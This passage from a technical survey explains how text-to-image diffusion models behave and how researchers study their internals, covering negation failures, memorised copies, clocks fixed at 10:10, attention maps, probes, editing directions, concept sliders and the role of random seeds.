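Toker and several of the same colleagues later examined the padding that fills a short prompt up to the fixed length. In *Padding Tone* (2025), they replaced either the rows for the words or the rows for the padding with rows from an empty prompt, then generated pictures from 500 prompts with ten seeds each. In Stable Diffusion 2, replacing the padding changed nothing and keeping only the padding gave unrelated pictures, as expected if the padding contains nothing useful. In two models whose builders had trained the text encoder together with the denoiser, the padding rows alone produced pictures related to the prompt.

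Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX gave a third result. Their encoders put almost nothing useful into the padding, but their denoisers change the text rows and seem to use the padding rows for storage. To test this, the researchers replaced the word rows before every attention layer at every step, so that only the padding could influence the picture. For FLUX, the resulting pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.72 to those from the full prompt, compared with 0.46 when the researchers replaced the padding too. With "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone gave a cosy style but did not match the rest of the prompt. Someone tracing an odd detail in a FLUX picture would therefore have to check rows that correspond to no word in the prompt.

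### A room with no elephant

For years, text-to-image models reliably drew an elephant when asked for "a room with no elephant", partly because of what CLIP learned. People caption pictures with what is in them, and *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of captions contain a negation. CLIP could therefore nearly always ignore the word "no" and still match a picture with its caption. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) shows the effect in a multiple-choice test on a standard set of photographs. CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer stated what was present, but 3% of the time when it stated what was absent, which is much worse than guessing.

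Cross-attention adds to the problem because each patch of the picture takes a weighted average of the text rows' values, and the weights are always positive. The word "no" therefore cannot simply subtract "elephant" from the mixture. It can help only if the encoder has already changed the row for "elephant", or if other rows counteract it. The information is not entirely missing, since *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, 2024) located parts of CLIP's encoder that process negation.

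CLIP does not seem to be the whole cause of the trouble with negation. *Know "No" Better* (2025) describes NegationCLIP, an encoder retrained on 229,000 generated picture-caption pairs that include negations. When Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues put it into Stable Diffusion 1.5 for *NegT2IBench* (2026), accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs used different guidance strengths, so the comparison does not isolate the encoder's effect. Newer models such as FLUX.2 are better evidence, because they use language models instead of CLIP and still have the problem.

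Elfatairy and colleagues tested eleven open models and configurations on prompts that negate a property or a relation rather than the presence of an object. For colour, accuracy fell from 85.0% on prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% on prompts like "a non-red cup". If the models had ignored "non" and drawn the same pictures, at most 15% of the negated prompts would have succeeded. The negation therefore had some effect, but the models still failed on more than two-thirds of the negated colour prompts.

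Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, included absent objects, as in "a desk without a lamp". They generated a matching pair of pictures for each of about 152,000 pairs of prompts and scored

sensitivity = presence of the thing when requested − presence when negated

where three recognition models estimate presence on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect model would score 1. If the estimates are 0.65 and 0.61, the score is 0.04, which is about what the best open model achieved over the whole test. On one shared set of prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and the open models averaged 0.027.

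The low numbers are partly due to the recognition models, whose labels matched people's judgments poorly. But people also saw the negated thing or property in 87.3% of the pictures they checked from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. They did not check any pictures from GPT-Image-1.5, which is older than OpenAI's current image model.

Gautam and colleagues also tested whether negation can make a thing appear only when the prompt forbids it. People judged that this happened in 0.5% of pairs. However, neither this study nor *NegT2IBench* included a neutral prompt that doesn't mention the thing at all. A picture of a village may include streetlights whether or not the prompt says "no streetlights", so testing whether mentioning them makes them more likely would require a third picture, made from the prompt "a village".

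### Copies and what they have in common

Sometimes a model generates a particular picture because it is reproducing one from its training data. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for copies of the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in Stable Diffusion's training set. They used each picture's caption as a prompt and generated 500 pictures from different noise, 175 million in all. If many of the 500 were nearly identical, they took this as a sign of copying and compared them with the original.

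They found 109 near-copies, about one for every 3,200 captions, even though they had picked the captions most likely to produce them. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, says they recovered over a thousand pictures from text-to-image models, but this seems to be a mix-up. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), 1,280 of the recovered pictures came from models trained without captions on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs.

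Duplication is a good explanation because researchers can use it to decide where to look before they generate anything. The survey also reports that extraction succeeds more often when there are more duplicates, and that removing them reduces copying. Some copying remains even then. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, recovered pictures from newer systems, including some whose builders had removed duplicates. Many were what Webster calls template verbatims, which reproduce a training picture except for some region that varies. A program that compares whole pictures could easily miss near-duplicates that differ in one region.

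(Copying might also explain a recurring face such as Loab's. Anyone who knew the model and had its training pictures could search them for her.)

### Ten past ten

A model can also reproduce something that thousands of different pictures have in common. Advertisers usually set watches to 10:10, and generated clocks usually show the same time. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) reports a test of 52 models, in which every picture had to contain three identical clocks. When the prompt specified no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures.

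The prompts then asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The 20 current models got all three right in 34% of pictures when the prompt gave the times in digits, and in 30% when it described the positions of the hands. Adding a drawing of the dial raised the share to 75%. The models can therefore often draw other times, and much of the difficulty must lie in turning the words into hand positions.

*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) also found that models often drew clocks showing 10:10, even when prompts asked for a range of times. This happened with 26.2% of clocks from Flux.1, 48.0% from its successor Flux.2, 33.7% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 47.0% from Google's Gemini Nano Banana.

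The usual explanation is that the training pictures include many advertisements and few captions state the time, so the word "clock" comes to imply hands at 10:10. This fits the results well, but people proposed it after seeing the clocks. A proper test would count how often each time appears in a training set, or train two models on the same pictures, with the correct time added to the captions for only one. The explanation also suggests looking for similar effects wherever photographs share a detail that captions leave out. In *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, Kasaei and Rohban (2025) propose candidates such as white, tiered wedding cakes and horses with riders, but they did not measure any of them.

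### New pictures from old patches

The rarity of copies is itself a puzzle, because a denoiser that did its training task perfectly would produce nothing else. For a given noisy picture, the best possible estimate of the clean one is an average of all the training pictures, in which nearer ones count for more. Leaving out a rescaling,

weight of picture i = exp(−dᵢ²/2σ²) / sum of exp(−dⱼ²/2σ²) over all pictures j

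where dᵢ is the distance from the noisy picture to training picture i and σ is the amount of noise. Take two training pictures with squared distances of 4 and 6. With σ² = 1 the weights are 73% and 27%. With σ² = 0.1 and the same distances they are 99.995% and 0.005%. As the noise falls, one training picture takes over, and the result is a copy of it.

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) argue that real denoisers avoid this because of two restrictions. A network made only of convolutions estimates each pixel from a limited patch around it and applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. The formula above then applies to each patch separately, and the matching patch can come from any position in any training picture. One part of a new face might follow one photograph while the part next to it follows another. Neighbouring patches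 have to be consistent where they overlap, but distant ones do not. A picture with ten regions, each of which could follow either of two sources, would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations.

This would also explain extra limbs. Late in the process the patches are small and nothing in the calculation counts sleeves, so a patch that contains a piece of sleeve looks fine whether the shirt has two sleeves or three.

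The theory has passed a stricter test than most explanations of odd pictures, because it accurately predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli use the training set and the starting noise to calculate what the network should draw. They don't use the network's learned parameters, although they first adjust the patch size for each noise level to fit the network. They compared the calculated pictures with the network's own using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. The median was between 0.94 and 0.96 on four collections of small pictures, of handwritten digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects.

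The theory applies to simple networks, though. For a U-Net with attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture exchange information, the median on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.77. The models also took no written prompts. Diffusion transformers rely on attention throughout, so the theory's account of a six-fingered hand in a recent text-to-image model is only an analogy.

Bonnaire and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, offer an explanation that does not depend on patches. They distinguish the point in training when a network begins to produce good pictures from the later point when it begins to copy its training pictures. In their experiments with U-Nets, the first point stayed about the same however many training pictures there were, while the second moved later in proportion to that number. Suppose that with 1,000 pictures, good results appear after 20,000 steps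 and copies after 100,000. With 10,000 pictures, good results would still appear after about 20,000 steps, but copies only after about a million. Stopping training between the two points gives a model that draws new pictures, even if the network is large enough to store every training picture. They also derived the same pattern mathematically for a simplified network.

The two-stage result implies that doubling the training data should double the time before copying starts, which anyone training a model can check. The result concerns a training set as a whole, so it does not predict which pictures a model will copy first. A picture with hundreds of duplicates might reach the copying stage long before the rest, because the network trains on it hundreds of times as often. That would fit what Carlini and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion, but testing it would require planting known numbers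 of duplicates and recording when each picture begins to reappear.

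## Reading the inside of the denoiser, from 2022

Editing the text encoder's output can show that an oddity came from the encoded prompt, but not what the denoiser did with it. The denoiser turns the encoded prompt into a layout, objects and surfaces, and the intermediate results look mostly like noise. Since 2022, researchers have tried to follow this process inside the network. Some trace each word to a region of the picture. Others train small classifiers to read a property such as depth from the activations, look for a change to the activations that alters one thing in the picture, or copy activations from one run into another to find out which layers matter.

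### Tracing words to regions

At every cross-attention layer, each patch of the picture takes some share of its mixture from each token, so the shares for one token already form a rough map. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined these maps for Stable Diffusion 2. They enlarged each one to the size of the picture and added them up:

value of a word at a pixel = sum of its attention shares there, over all layers and steps

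To get an outline, they kept every pixel that reached a set fraction of the map's highest value. If "hat" reaches 50 at its strongest pixel and the fraction is 40%, the outline includes every pixel at 20 or above. A more direct method would be to alter the input slightly and see which pixels change, but in pilot experiments even minor alterations produced a very different image.

To check the outlines, the researchers generated 100 pictures from ordinary captions and 100 from captions with randomly swapped nouns, then outlined the objects by hand. They used the same overlap score as *GAN Dissection*, in which 1 is a perfect match. At the 40% setting, the maps scored 0.61 on ordinary captions and 0.58 on swapped ones. Marking the whole picture scored about 0.2. CLIPSeg, a network trained to outline things named in a text, scored 0.72 and 0.71. The attention maps therefore locate nouns fairly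 well, even in scenes unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data.

The maps are harder to interpret when a picture doesn't match its prompt. For prompts that named two things of the same kind, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", both appeared in 52% of pictures, compared with 61% for unrelated pairs. The two words' maps also overlapped about twice as much, at 0.47 against 0.23. The overlap might cause the failures, but it could equally result from them. If the model draws only a zebra, the picture has no giraffe for the "giraffe" map to highlight, so that map may highlight the zebra instead.

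Tang and colleagues have better evidence on adjectives because they changed the prompt. In "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" spread far beyond the shovel. When they held the layout fixed and replaced "rusty" with "wooden", the shed turned wooden too.

An attention share measures how much a token contributes to a mixture, but later layers may not use that contribution. The map also belongs to a position in the text rather than strictly to a word. In CLIP, every row draws on the rows before it, so the row for "shovel" can contain information about rust, and someone who traced a rusty patch to "shovel" would blame the wrong word. Adding up all the maps also hides differences between attention heads, the separate attention calculations that each layer runs in parallel. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) therefore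 selects the heads that respond most to a given concept.

Models with joint attention need a different procedure. Their text rows change along with the picture, and a word outside the prompt has no row. Adding the word to the prompt would give it a row but also change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in Flux by running extra "concept tokens" alongside the prompt. At each layer, these tokens gather information from the image patches and from one another, but the patches and the prompt take none from them. The method then compares each patch's attention output with that of each concept and converts the scores into shares with softmax.

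They tested the maps on two sets of photographs in which the objects' outlines were known, adding noise to each photograph before passing it through the model. One set had 4,276 photographs with a single main object, and the other had 1,449 that could contain several.

| Method | Model | Overlap, one object | Overlap, several objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 0.65 | 0.11 |
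| Raw attention shares | Flux | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 0.71 | 0.51 |

A patch's shares add up to 1, so the method has to assign every patch to something on the user's list. In the single-object test, the list contained the correct name and some fixed backgrounds such as "grass" and "sky". If the list for a photograph of a cat contained only "dragon" and "sky", the method would probably label the cat "dragon". Because the concept tokens cannot affect the picture, ConceptAttention shows where something is but not what caused it. It could outline an unexpected face without identifying any part of the prompt as its source.

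### Depth in the early steps

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and learns to predict some property of the picture. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used probes to test whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents the layout of a scene in three dimensions, although it trained only on flat pictures. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept 617. They had no true depths for invented scenes, so two other networks supplied the labels. TRACER marked the main object in each picture, and MiDaS estimated how near each pixel was.

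The probes were linear, which means that each prediction is a weighted sum of the activations at one position. A simple probe can do little computation of its own, so if it succeeds, the information must already be present in an accessible form. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for every self-attention layer, where image patches exchange information with one another, and for every step. For the main object they scored

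Dice = 2 × area in both / (area of prediction + area of label)

Two regions of 100 pixels that share 50 score 0.5 on this measure, compared with 0.33 on the overlap score above.

| Source of the activations | Step | Main object (Dice, higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Trained denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Denoiser with random parameters | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
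| Image autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Image autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The denoiser with random parameters is an important control because a probe with hundreds of inputs can find accidental patterns. Here, such patterns produced a score of only 0.30.

The probe worked surprisingly early. In one example it outlined the main object at the second step, when the decoded picture still looked like static to a person. By step 5 the scores had nearly levelled off. TRACER could not find the object in such noisy pictures, but the comparison is weak because TRACER never trained on noisy pictures, which made up nearly all of the denoiser's training.

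A probe can find information in the activations that the denoiser doesn't use. To test whether the denoiser uses the outline of the main object, Chen and colleagues moved the outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe predicted the moved outline, then let the model finish the picture with the prompt and starting noise unchanged. Over about 1,850 interventions, the new object matched the moved outline with a median Dice score of 0.69. The object in the unedited picture scored 0.46 against the same outline, since a large object shifted by a hundred pixels still overlaps its old position. A similar intervention on depth lowered the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. Late interventions could not move the object effectively.

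This is good evidence that the activations a probe reads help to determine the layout. It's less clear that they represent depth in the ordinary sense. "Depth" here means the output of MiDaS, which was also used to evaluate the edited pictures. If MiDaS relies partly on blur or on height in the frame, the probe may have learned those cues. When Chen and colleagues inserted a second object and moved it back in the depth map, it appeared farther away in the picture. But they had also shrunk the object in the map by hand to keep the perspective plausible, and they show only a few examples.

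They also discarded visibly distorted pictures, about a tenth of the total, because the labelling networks could not handle them. That was reasonable for their purpose, but distorted pictures are often the ones people most want explained.

### Adding a direction

GAN researchers had edited faces by adding a fixed list of numbers to the generator's input. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, found that something similar works inside a diffusion model if the addition happens at the U-Net's bottleneck, its narrowest layer. They named the activations there "h-space". The edit is

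h' = h + a·v

where h is the original activation, v the direction and a the strength. Take a bottleneck with three numbers instead of the usual tens of thousands. If h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), the direction for smiling is v = (0.2, 0.4, −0.1) and a = 1.5, then

h' = (0.5 + 0.30, −1.0 + 0.60, 2.0 − 0.15) = (0.80, −0.40, 1.85)

and the rest of the network continues from h'. With a = −1.5 the result is (0.20, −1.60, 2.15), which should make the face smile less.

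Kwon and colleagues used CLIP to find the direction. They adjusted it until the change in the picture's embedding pointed the same way as the change in the text's embedding from "face" to "smiling face", with a penalty for changing the picture too much. Finding one direction took 1,000 pictures and about 20 minutes on three graphics processors.

Kwon and colleagues also had to alter the sampler, which uses each noise prediction both to estimate the finished picture and to put back a smaller amount of noise for the next step. They calculated that the effects of a shift in the prediction almost cancel out between the two uses, so they applied the edit only to the estimate. This required running the network twice per step. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) later reported very similar edits from adding a scaled direction, without the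 second run.

A smile direction found on one face also made other faces smile. Doubling a shift roughly doubled its effect, reversing its sign reversed the effect, and adding two directions combined their effects. A single shift, averaged over 20 images and all the edited steps, gave nearly the same pictures as a separate shift for each step. Eighty people compared the h-space edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each edit. They preferred the h-space edits in 95% of comparisons for ordinary facial changes, and in 63% for changes to styles absent from the training photographs.

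v may contain other attributes besides a smile, even though people preferred the edited pictures. InterFaceGAN's directions mixed attributes that were correlated in the training photographs, and the same could happen in a diffusion model.

A bigger limitation is that Kwon and colleagues used models without text prompts, each trained on one kind of picture, such as aligned faces or churches. They noted that Stable Diffusion needed separate research because its structure might give the same space a different meaning.

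Diffusion transformers raise a further problem because their layers are all the same size, so there is no bottleneck to choose. *FluxSpace* (2025) edits the outputs of attention layers instead. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a direction after a chosen layer, but only at patches that cover the object to be changed. It takes the direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of features, and scales the strength a to the typical size of the activations at each step. Adding more of v does not always produce more of the property. In one example, doubling the strength made a dress no better a match for "red dress" but nearly doubled the change in the rest of the picture.

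### Directions that hold only nearby

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, looked for directions without descriptions or labels. They started from a particular noisy picture x and asked which small changes to it would alter the bottleneck activations most. For small changes, the relationship is approximately

change in h = J·v

where J is a table of sensitivities, with one entry for every pair of a number in x and a number in h. Suppose that x has only two numbers. Raising the first by 0.1 moves h by 0.3, and raising the second by 0.1 moves h by 0.05 at right angles to that. The most sensitive direction then lies along the first number. Park and colleagues find this direction, then the most sensitive one at right angles to it, and so on. The approach uses Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, in which the measure of distance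 can vary from place to place.

To edit a picture, they move x along one of these directions at a single step and let the model finish denoising. A person then looks at the result and names the change. Edits at the start of denoising changed coarse properties, such as age or species, while edits 40% of the way through changed details such as expression and the colour of a nose.

They next tested whether a direction from one picture would work on another. It worked consistently at the first step, but the transferred edits were unsatisfactory 40% of the way through. Consistent with this, measurements on 15 pictures showed that their sets of sensitive directions grew further apart as denoising proceeded. A direction for a coarse property can therefore apply to many pictures, but a direction for a fine detail may have to be found again for each one.

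Park and colleagues also gave Stable Diffusion 50 captions and found that similar captions led to similar sets of directions, especially in the early steps. With the prompt "lion", all the leading directions changed lion-like features.

The paper gives no success rate for the edits, and a direction to which the model is sensitive does not necessarily have a clear meaning. One direction that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, and some directions in Stable Diffusion caused abrupt changes. The method also measures sensitivity only as far as the bottleneck, at one step. Following a change through to the finished picture would take far more computation because, as *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, the calculation would have to pass through every remaining step, of which there may be a hundred. Researchers still combine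 h-space editing with local geometry, as in *GeoNaviDiff* (2026).

### Sliders made from weights

Concept Sliders change the network's parameters instead of its activations. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train a LoRA, the kind of small add-on that Fraser used for Monroe's face, so that the modified denoiser predicts

new prediction = e(x, person) + η[e(x, old person) − e(x, young person)]

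where η sets the strength used in training. If the original predictions for one number are 0.30, 0.34 and 0.26, and η is 2, the target is 0.30 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.46. The formula resembles guidance, but training stores the difference in the LoRA. The user can then scale the LoRA up or down without running the extra prompts.

A slider trained on a single pair of prompts sometimes also changed other attributes. To keep an age slider from changing race, Gandikota and colleagues added the names of races to both prompts. This works only for side effects that someone has thought to list.

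The researchers scored the edits on Stable Diffusion XL by how much they raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the new description, and by LPIPS, a network's estimate of how different two pictures look. The age slider raised CLIP similarity by 3.93 points with an LPIPS of 0.06. Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits attention maps, raised it by 1.10 with an LPIPS of 0.15. The slider's LPIPS was low partly because the researchers left the slider off for the first steps, when the layout forms. But a comparison method that also started late, by adding prompts partway through, raised CLIP similarity by 3.14 and still had an LPIPS of 0.13.

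The result makes sliders useful for control, but they are weaker evidence about what was in the model before they were trained, because training can create an association as well as expose one. The training target comes from the original model's predictions for "old" and "young", so the model must already have distinguished the two, but it may not have represented age as a single direction in any layer.

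A later version of the idea, *FreeSliders* (2025), needs no training. Another, *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026), trains a LoRA whose positive and negative settings turn the lights in a scene on and off.

Gandikota and co-authors (2025) developed *SliderSpace* to find sliders without users having to specify them. Starting from one prompt, such as "a picture of a monster", it generates many pictures, converts them to CLIP embeddings and applies principal component analysis, the technique that GANSpace used on StyleGAN. It then trains one LoRA for each of the main directions of variation. People judged its results more diverse and more useful than those of other methods.

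This comes closest to listing what a model can draw for a given prompt. But the list depends on which pictures the model happened to generate, so a very rare result, such as one strange face in ten thousand, would barely affect the main directions. It also depends on how CLIP measures differences between pictures.

### Copying activations between runs

Causal tracing tests which parts of a model carry the information that makes a particular thing appear in an image. Basu and colleagues (2023) adapted it from research on language models in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. In the first of three runs, the model generates an image from the prompt as usual. In the second, the researchers add noise to the embedding of a word, such as the name of an object or a style, so that what it names no longer appears properly. In the third, they keep the noise but copy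 in the activations of one component from the first run. If the object or style reappears, that component can carry the information.

CLIP scores how well each picture matches the caption. As an invented example, suppose the normal picture scores 0.30, the corrupted one 0.15, and the one with a restored layer 0.27. Restoring that layer recovers 0.12 of the lost 0.15, or 80%. If restoring a different layer gives a score of 0.16, it recovers only 0.01, or about 7%.

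Stable Diffusion's denoiser spread information about objects, styles and other attributes over many components, and different attributes depended on different sets. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the relevant word or phrase, had a strong effect on all of them. Basu and colleagues changed or removed concepts by editing that layer alone. An edit took less than a second, about a thousand times faster than retraining, with comparable results.

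The successful edits show that the layer is a good place to intervene, but not that the encoder stores the appearance of an artist's paintings there. The noise enters at the embeddings just below this layer, so a repair there can reach all the later layers, which may partly explain why the effect is so strong.

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), Basu and another group of colleagues found that causal tracing could not pinpoint any such location in two newer models, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd. They instead gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers the text rows of an altered prompt, while all the other layers received the original ones. If the style disappeared from the picture, those few layers must have introduced it. Using this test, they found that a small fraction of the denoiser's layers controlled a style, an object or a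 fact.

The two tests measure different things, so the later result need not contradict the finding that information is spread throughout the denoiser. Restoring one layer shows whether that layer is enough when the rest of the network is working from a damaged prompt. If three layers are needed together, restoring any one of them may do nothing. Changing the prompt for a few layers shows where the style enters the network from the text, but the shapes and brushstrokes themselves may still depend on parameters throughout it.

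### Why the maps are hard to combine

Findings about h-space at one denoising step may not hold at the next. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) notes that a carefully trained h-space direction can keep its effect from step to step, while activations sampled directly from h-space are noisy and inconsistent. *SCALEX* (2025) reports the same difficulty. Both papers avoid it with an add-on that lets the model estimate the finished picture in one pass, so they need only one set of activations. This makes it easier to search for directions, but any they find have to be tested again in the ordinary model. Some properties are more stable. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), the h-space activations for different artists' styles formed separate clusters at all four noise levels tested.

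Individual units are also unreliable guides, because a network can represent more concepts than it has units. Three concepts fit into two numbers if each has its own direction:

cat = (1, 0), rust = (−0.5, 0.87), fog = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number responds to all three, so no single name fits that unit. Edits also interfere with one another, because adding the cat direction moves the activation half as far away from both rust and fog. This interference is tolerable if the three seldom occur together. Stable Diffusion's bottleneck has 1,280 numbers at each position, which leaves room for a great many overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate them.

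The directions that edit an image can also depend on the prompt. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) found a direction in Stable Diffusion that zoomed out from different pictures made with the same prompt, but each prompt had its own set of directions. In models trained only on faces, one set had worked for all the pictures. Someone who finds a direction for "frightening" in portraits would therefore have to test it again on landscapes. *SphereEdit* (2026) still describes some common editing techniques as "fragile to prompts".

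Finally, the labels on these maps come from outside the denoiser. People named Park's directions, TRACER and MiDaS supplied the labels for Chen's probes, and CLIP supplied them for h-space. Searching without labels does not remove the problem, since Locatello and colleagues had proved that pictures alone cannot determine which factors are the real ones. An outside model may also divide concepts differently from the denoiser. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) sorted pictures of a concept into variants, such as bicycles and motorbikes for "bike". CLIP's embeddings separated the variants more clearly than the diffusion model's own features did. But when the researchers grouped pictures by CLIP and then averaged each group inside the diffusion model, the averages did not always match the groups.

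## Seeds, thresholds and sudden changes in the picture, from 2023

Editing a picture by adding a direction works because a small change in a model's internal numbers usually changes the picture only slightly. But sometimes a small change has a large effect, even when researchers can inspect every component of the model. Replacing "photo" with "photograph" in a prompt can change how many objects appear, and a shift of about one hundred-thousandth in the starting noise can turn a mountain into a lion. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much depends on the noise, when during denoising a picture's main features are settled, and how abruptly one kind of picture changes into another.

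### Seeds with lasting habits

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) studied how the noise from different seeds affects pictures made by Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, a model that draws a picture in a single step. The study ran 22,512 prompts with the same 1,024 seeds in both models, which gave about 46 million pictures. A classifier trained on 9,000 pictures per seed then identified the seed behind new pictures with 99.99% accuracy for Stable Diffusion and 99.96% for SDXL Turbo. Guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time.

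The researchers could not tell what the classifier was responding to. It may have been a trace of the noise too faint for a person to see, so the scores don't prove that seeds change pictures in ways viewers would notice. But some effects were visible. In Stable Diffusion, certain seeds tended to give greyscale pictures whatever the prompt, and others tended to add borders. Seed 0 occasionally put a thick dark bar down the left side, and seed 50 sometimes added a photo frame. With prompts such as "a pale bowl" and "a round bowl", each seed kept the bowl at about the same size and depth. Someone who tries ten prompts without changing the seed could find the same odd feature in several pictures and wrongly blame the wording.

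Over 10,000 prompts, the best seed in Stable Diffusion had an FID of 21.60 and the worst 31.97, and the ranking largely held for another 10,000 prompts. Drawing from a pool of 65 good seeds instead of using random ones improved the FID much less than this gap suggests, from 19.33 to 19.05. Random seeds scored better than the best single seed, probably because FID also improves with variety and a single seed repeats its compositions.

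The researchers also switched seeds partway through a 40-step run and saw no visible effect. This result is not very informative because, in its usual setting, the sampler they used adds no noise after the start, so the second seed had nothing to influence.

The composition a seed tends to produce can affect whether a picture matches its prompt. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of various kinds and generated 480 pictures for each of five seeds. A vision-language model counted the objects. The best seed gave the right number in 41.0% of pictures and the worst in 28.3%. On kinds of object not used in the first test, the figures were 38.3% and 17.5%. Seeds that spread objects across the picture did better than seeds that crowded them into a small area.

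Li and colleagues then ranked 100 seeds for each number of objects from two to six and used only the top three. Accuracy on new prompts rose from 37.5% to 43.0% in Stable Diffusion, and from 34.3% to 40.3% in PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, so the effect is not limited to U-Nets. In Stable Diffusion, nearly all the gain came from requests for three or four objects, and accuracy fell slightly for two and five.

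### Falling to one side

If the noise favours neither of two pictures, something still has to tip the balance. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, worked through the simplest case, in which each "picture" is a single number and the training data contain only −1 and +1, equally often. Partway through denoising, the working value is

x = θ·y + √(1 − θ²)·noise

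where y is the finished value and θ rises from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). If the denoiser is exact and the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, then

chance of ending at +1 = 1 / [1 + exp(−2θx/(1 − θ²))]

| θ | x = −0.1 | x = 0.1 | x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 49% | 51% | 59% |
| 0.64 | 45% | 55% | 88% |
| 0.90 | 28% | 72% | 99.98% |
| 0.99 | 0.005% | 99.995% | Over 99.999% |

The difference between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1 hardly matters early on, but near the end it almost completely determines the result. A change of the same size has very little effect far from the midpoint. At θ = 0.90, for example, moving x from 0.9 to 0.7 still leaves a 99.9% chance of +1.

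Raya and Ambrogioni calculated that the average pull on x is toward the midpoint until θ reaches about 0.64, so random nudges before then mostly die away. After that the midpoint becomes unstable, like the top of a ridge, and x rolls toward one end or the other. Nudges around this moment have the most influence because the process amplifies them. After a later nudge, x usually gets pulled back to the nearer end.

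Many samplers add no fresh noise, so the starting value alone determines the result. With these samplers, every positive start ends at +1 and every negative start ends at −1. Starts of 0.001 and −0.001 therefore end at opposite values, even though they are much closer together than 0.5 and 1.5, which both end at +1.

Raya and Ambrogioni looked for such a threshold in trained networks by skipping the early part of denoising and giving the network pure noise at a point where it would normally receive a partly formed picture. On five collections of small pictures, quality stayed about the same as the starting point moved later, then dropped sharply past a certain point. This is indirect evidence that little of importance happens before the threshold. The paths to two particular pictures separated considerably later than this drop suggested, so a real model probably has many thresholds.

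Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, used a more direct test. They stopped a run partway, made two copies of the working image, and let each copy finish with its own fresh noise. Copies made early ended in the same one of two classes half the time, as chance would predict. Copies made late always did. Their theory puts the change at about

θ = 1/√Λ

where Λ is the variance of the training pictures along the direction in which they differ most. For pandas and seashores, Λ was 3.05 at 16 × 16 pixels and 12.11 at 32 × 32, which puts the thresholds at 0.57 and 0.29. The larger pictures thus settled on a class while the working image was much noisier, presumably because more pixels carried evidence of the class. (The formula is an approximation for large Λ, so it does not give 0.64 for the two-number example, where Λ is 1.)

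The predictions fitted all five image collections well, but each collection contained only two clearly different classes, and the models took no written prompts. In *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026) extended the work to Stable Diffusion 1.5. They tracked how uncertain the class of the finished picture remained at each noise level, and found that most of the uncertainty disappeared within a narrow range of noise levels.

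*Critical windows* (2024) introduced the name for such ranges. How sudden the changes look depends partly on how one measures time. *Blink of an eye* (2025) shows that, for two round clusters, the window's width does not depend on the number of dimensions. In the theory of Biroli and colleagues, the time from the threshold to the finished picture grows with the number of dimensions, so a window of fixed width becomes a smaller part of the whole process. Handke and colleagues showed that under another common noise schedule the window widens in step with that time, so the change never becomes sharp. They say it is unclear whether this matters in practice.

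### Layout first, detail later

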